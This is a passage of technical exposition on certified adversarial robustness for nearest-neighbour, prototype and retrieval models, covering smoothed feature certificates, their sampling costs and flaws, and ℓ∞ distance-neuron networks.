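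The proof bounds how fast g changes as the input moves in a given direction. This rate is the average of φ(x + z)z₁/σ², where z is the noise and z₁ is its component in that direction. Since φ always has length 1, the rate's length is at most the average of |z₁|/σ², which is √(2/π)/σ. Only one component of the noise appears, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of pixels or features.

The certified radius is the distance from g(x) to the bisector between two prototypes, divided by this constant. If that distance is 0.2 and σ is 1, the radius is 0.25.

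The published formula divides by the squared distance between the prototypes, although the paper's proof leads to the plain distance. This makes the radius too large when the prototypes are less than 1 apart. The method also measures only the distance to the bisector between the closest and second-closest prototypes, but the closest prototype's bisector with another prototype can be nearer. Suppose g(x) is at 0 on a line, with prototypes at 0.5, 0.55 and −0.6. The bisector between the first two is 0.525 away, but the bisector between the first and third is only 0.05 away. A valid certificate uses the smallest distance over all rival prototypes.

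Certifying a bird photograph took 0.04 seconds with 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. The program abstained on 1% to 4% of images because it could not determine which of two prototypes was closer.

Wu and colleagues search a collection of product photographs for the image closest to a query. They want the retrieved product to stay in the right class under attack. If d is the gap between the two nearest distances and feature lists have length at most 1, their radius is

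2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8).

With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the radius is 0.16. Two feature vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, which limits d to 2 and the radius to 1.35σ. Smoothing a classifier's labels has no such limit, and with 100,000 samples it can certify a radius of up to 3.8σ.

If only the class matters, one could treat the network and the 1-NN rule together as a base classifier and smooth its labels in the usual way. Averaging the features instead still defines a distance to every stored image, which a search needs to return the nearest image.

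Sampling error also reduces the certificate. To guarantee the result with 99% probability using 128 features, Wu and colleagues subtract about 0.07 from the measured gap with 100,000 noisy copies and about 0.22 with 10,000. They rejected roughly 4% of queries with the larger sample and 14% with the smaller, because the gap did not exceed the amount subtracted. The larger sample took three minutes per image.

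### Certificates for retrieval in 2026

Search systems for text and images now commonly compare features, and several papers from 2026 adapt the two-part certificate to these systems. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) considers a system that returns every item whose score against the query is above a threshold. Suppose all relevant items score at least m above the threshold and all others at least m below it. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, any change to the query smaller than m/L leaves the returned items the same. The bound has no factor of 2 because the stored items and the threshold stay fixed, so only one score has to move by m. Unlike a half-gap bound for 1-NN, this result covers many neighbours at once.

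The theorem assumes L but gives no way to find it. Many current networks for text and images are transformers, and Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

*Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) certifies that the closest prototype stays the same when the features change by less than a given radius. It states that this radius can be extended to the network's inputs only with a valid bound on the network's slope, and that the guarantee does not cover arbitrary changes to the raw data those inputs come from.

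*COMPLEX* (2026) uses features given by a fixed formula instead of a learned network. It certifies 1-NN on persistence modules, which are algebraic summaries of the shape of data. The formula also gives a lower bound on feature distances. Under the theorem's conditions, stored items with different labels that are far enough apart in the original distance have features at least ρ apart. If a new item's features are within ρ/2 of its nearest neighbour, every stored item with another label must be farther away than that neighbour. Sitawarin and Wagner's autoencoder had only an upper bound on how far features could move. The lower bound is hard to achieve in practice, and *COMPLEX* reports that the settings with certificates are still not the ones with high accuracy.

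### Networks whose neurons measure distances

The borrowing also goes the other way. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A distance neuron instead computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where the list w and the number b are learned. By the triangle inequality, changing every input by at most t changes the output by at most t. All the neurons in a layer have this property, so the layer's output also moves by at most t in the ℓ∞ norm. Any number of layers can follow one another and the constant remains 1, with no need for orthogonal weights. This would not work as well with Euclidean distance, because if n outputs each change by t, the list as a whole moves by √n · t.

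Two layers of distance neurons are enough to reproduce 1-NN with ℓ∞ distance. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

1. The first layer has one neuron for each stored image and outputs the distance to it, which is between 0 and 1.
2. The second layer has one neuron for each class. In the "cat" neuron, w is 2 for every distance to a cat and 0 for every other distance. The largest difference between the distances and w is then 2 minus the smallest cat distance.
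3. With b = −2, the neuron outputs minus the distance to the nearest cat.

The half-gap certificate uses these same scores, so the network has the same guarantee on separated data. Yang and colleagues measured a smallest distance of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, so the network would have a certificate of at least 0.106 at every training image. Its accuracy on new photographs could still be as poor as that of 1-NN.

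A weighted sum can certify a much smaller radius than the separation of the data allows. Suppose the task is to tell a black picture with d pixels from d other pictures, each with a different single white pixel. The black picture is at distance 1 from each of the others in the ℓ∞ norm, so a certified radius of 0.5 is possible. A weighted sum has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in this norm only if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. At least one pixel then has a weight of at most 1/d, so turning that pixel white raises the score by at most 1/d. The black picture and the picture with that white pixel therefore cannot both have a certified radius above 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for a picture the size of an MNIST digit. The maximum of all the pixels also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it is 0 for the black picture and 1 for every other picture, so it certifies the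 full 0.5.

The maximum is an order statistic, meaning the m-th smallest number in a list for some m. If every number in the list changes by at most t, each order statistic also changes by at most t. A neuron that outputs the m-th smallest distance to a class therefore also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and such neurons can reproduce the k-NN vote for two classes and odd k. The GroupSort activation in Lipschitz networks uses the same property.

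The network that beat the ℓ∞ prototypes in Voráček and Hein's comparison on MNIST was made of distance neurons and published by Zhang and colleagues in 2021. It classified 98.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 96.3% for the best prototypes. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.3 was 93.1%, close to its 95.3% accuracy under attack. The network and the prototypes were also trained differently, so the extra layers may not account for the whole gain.
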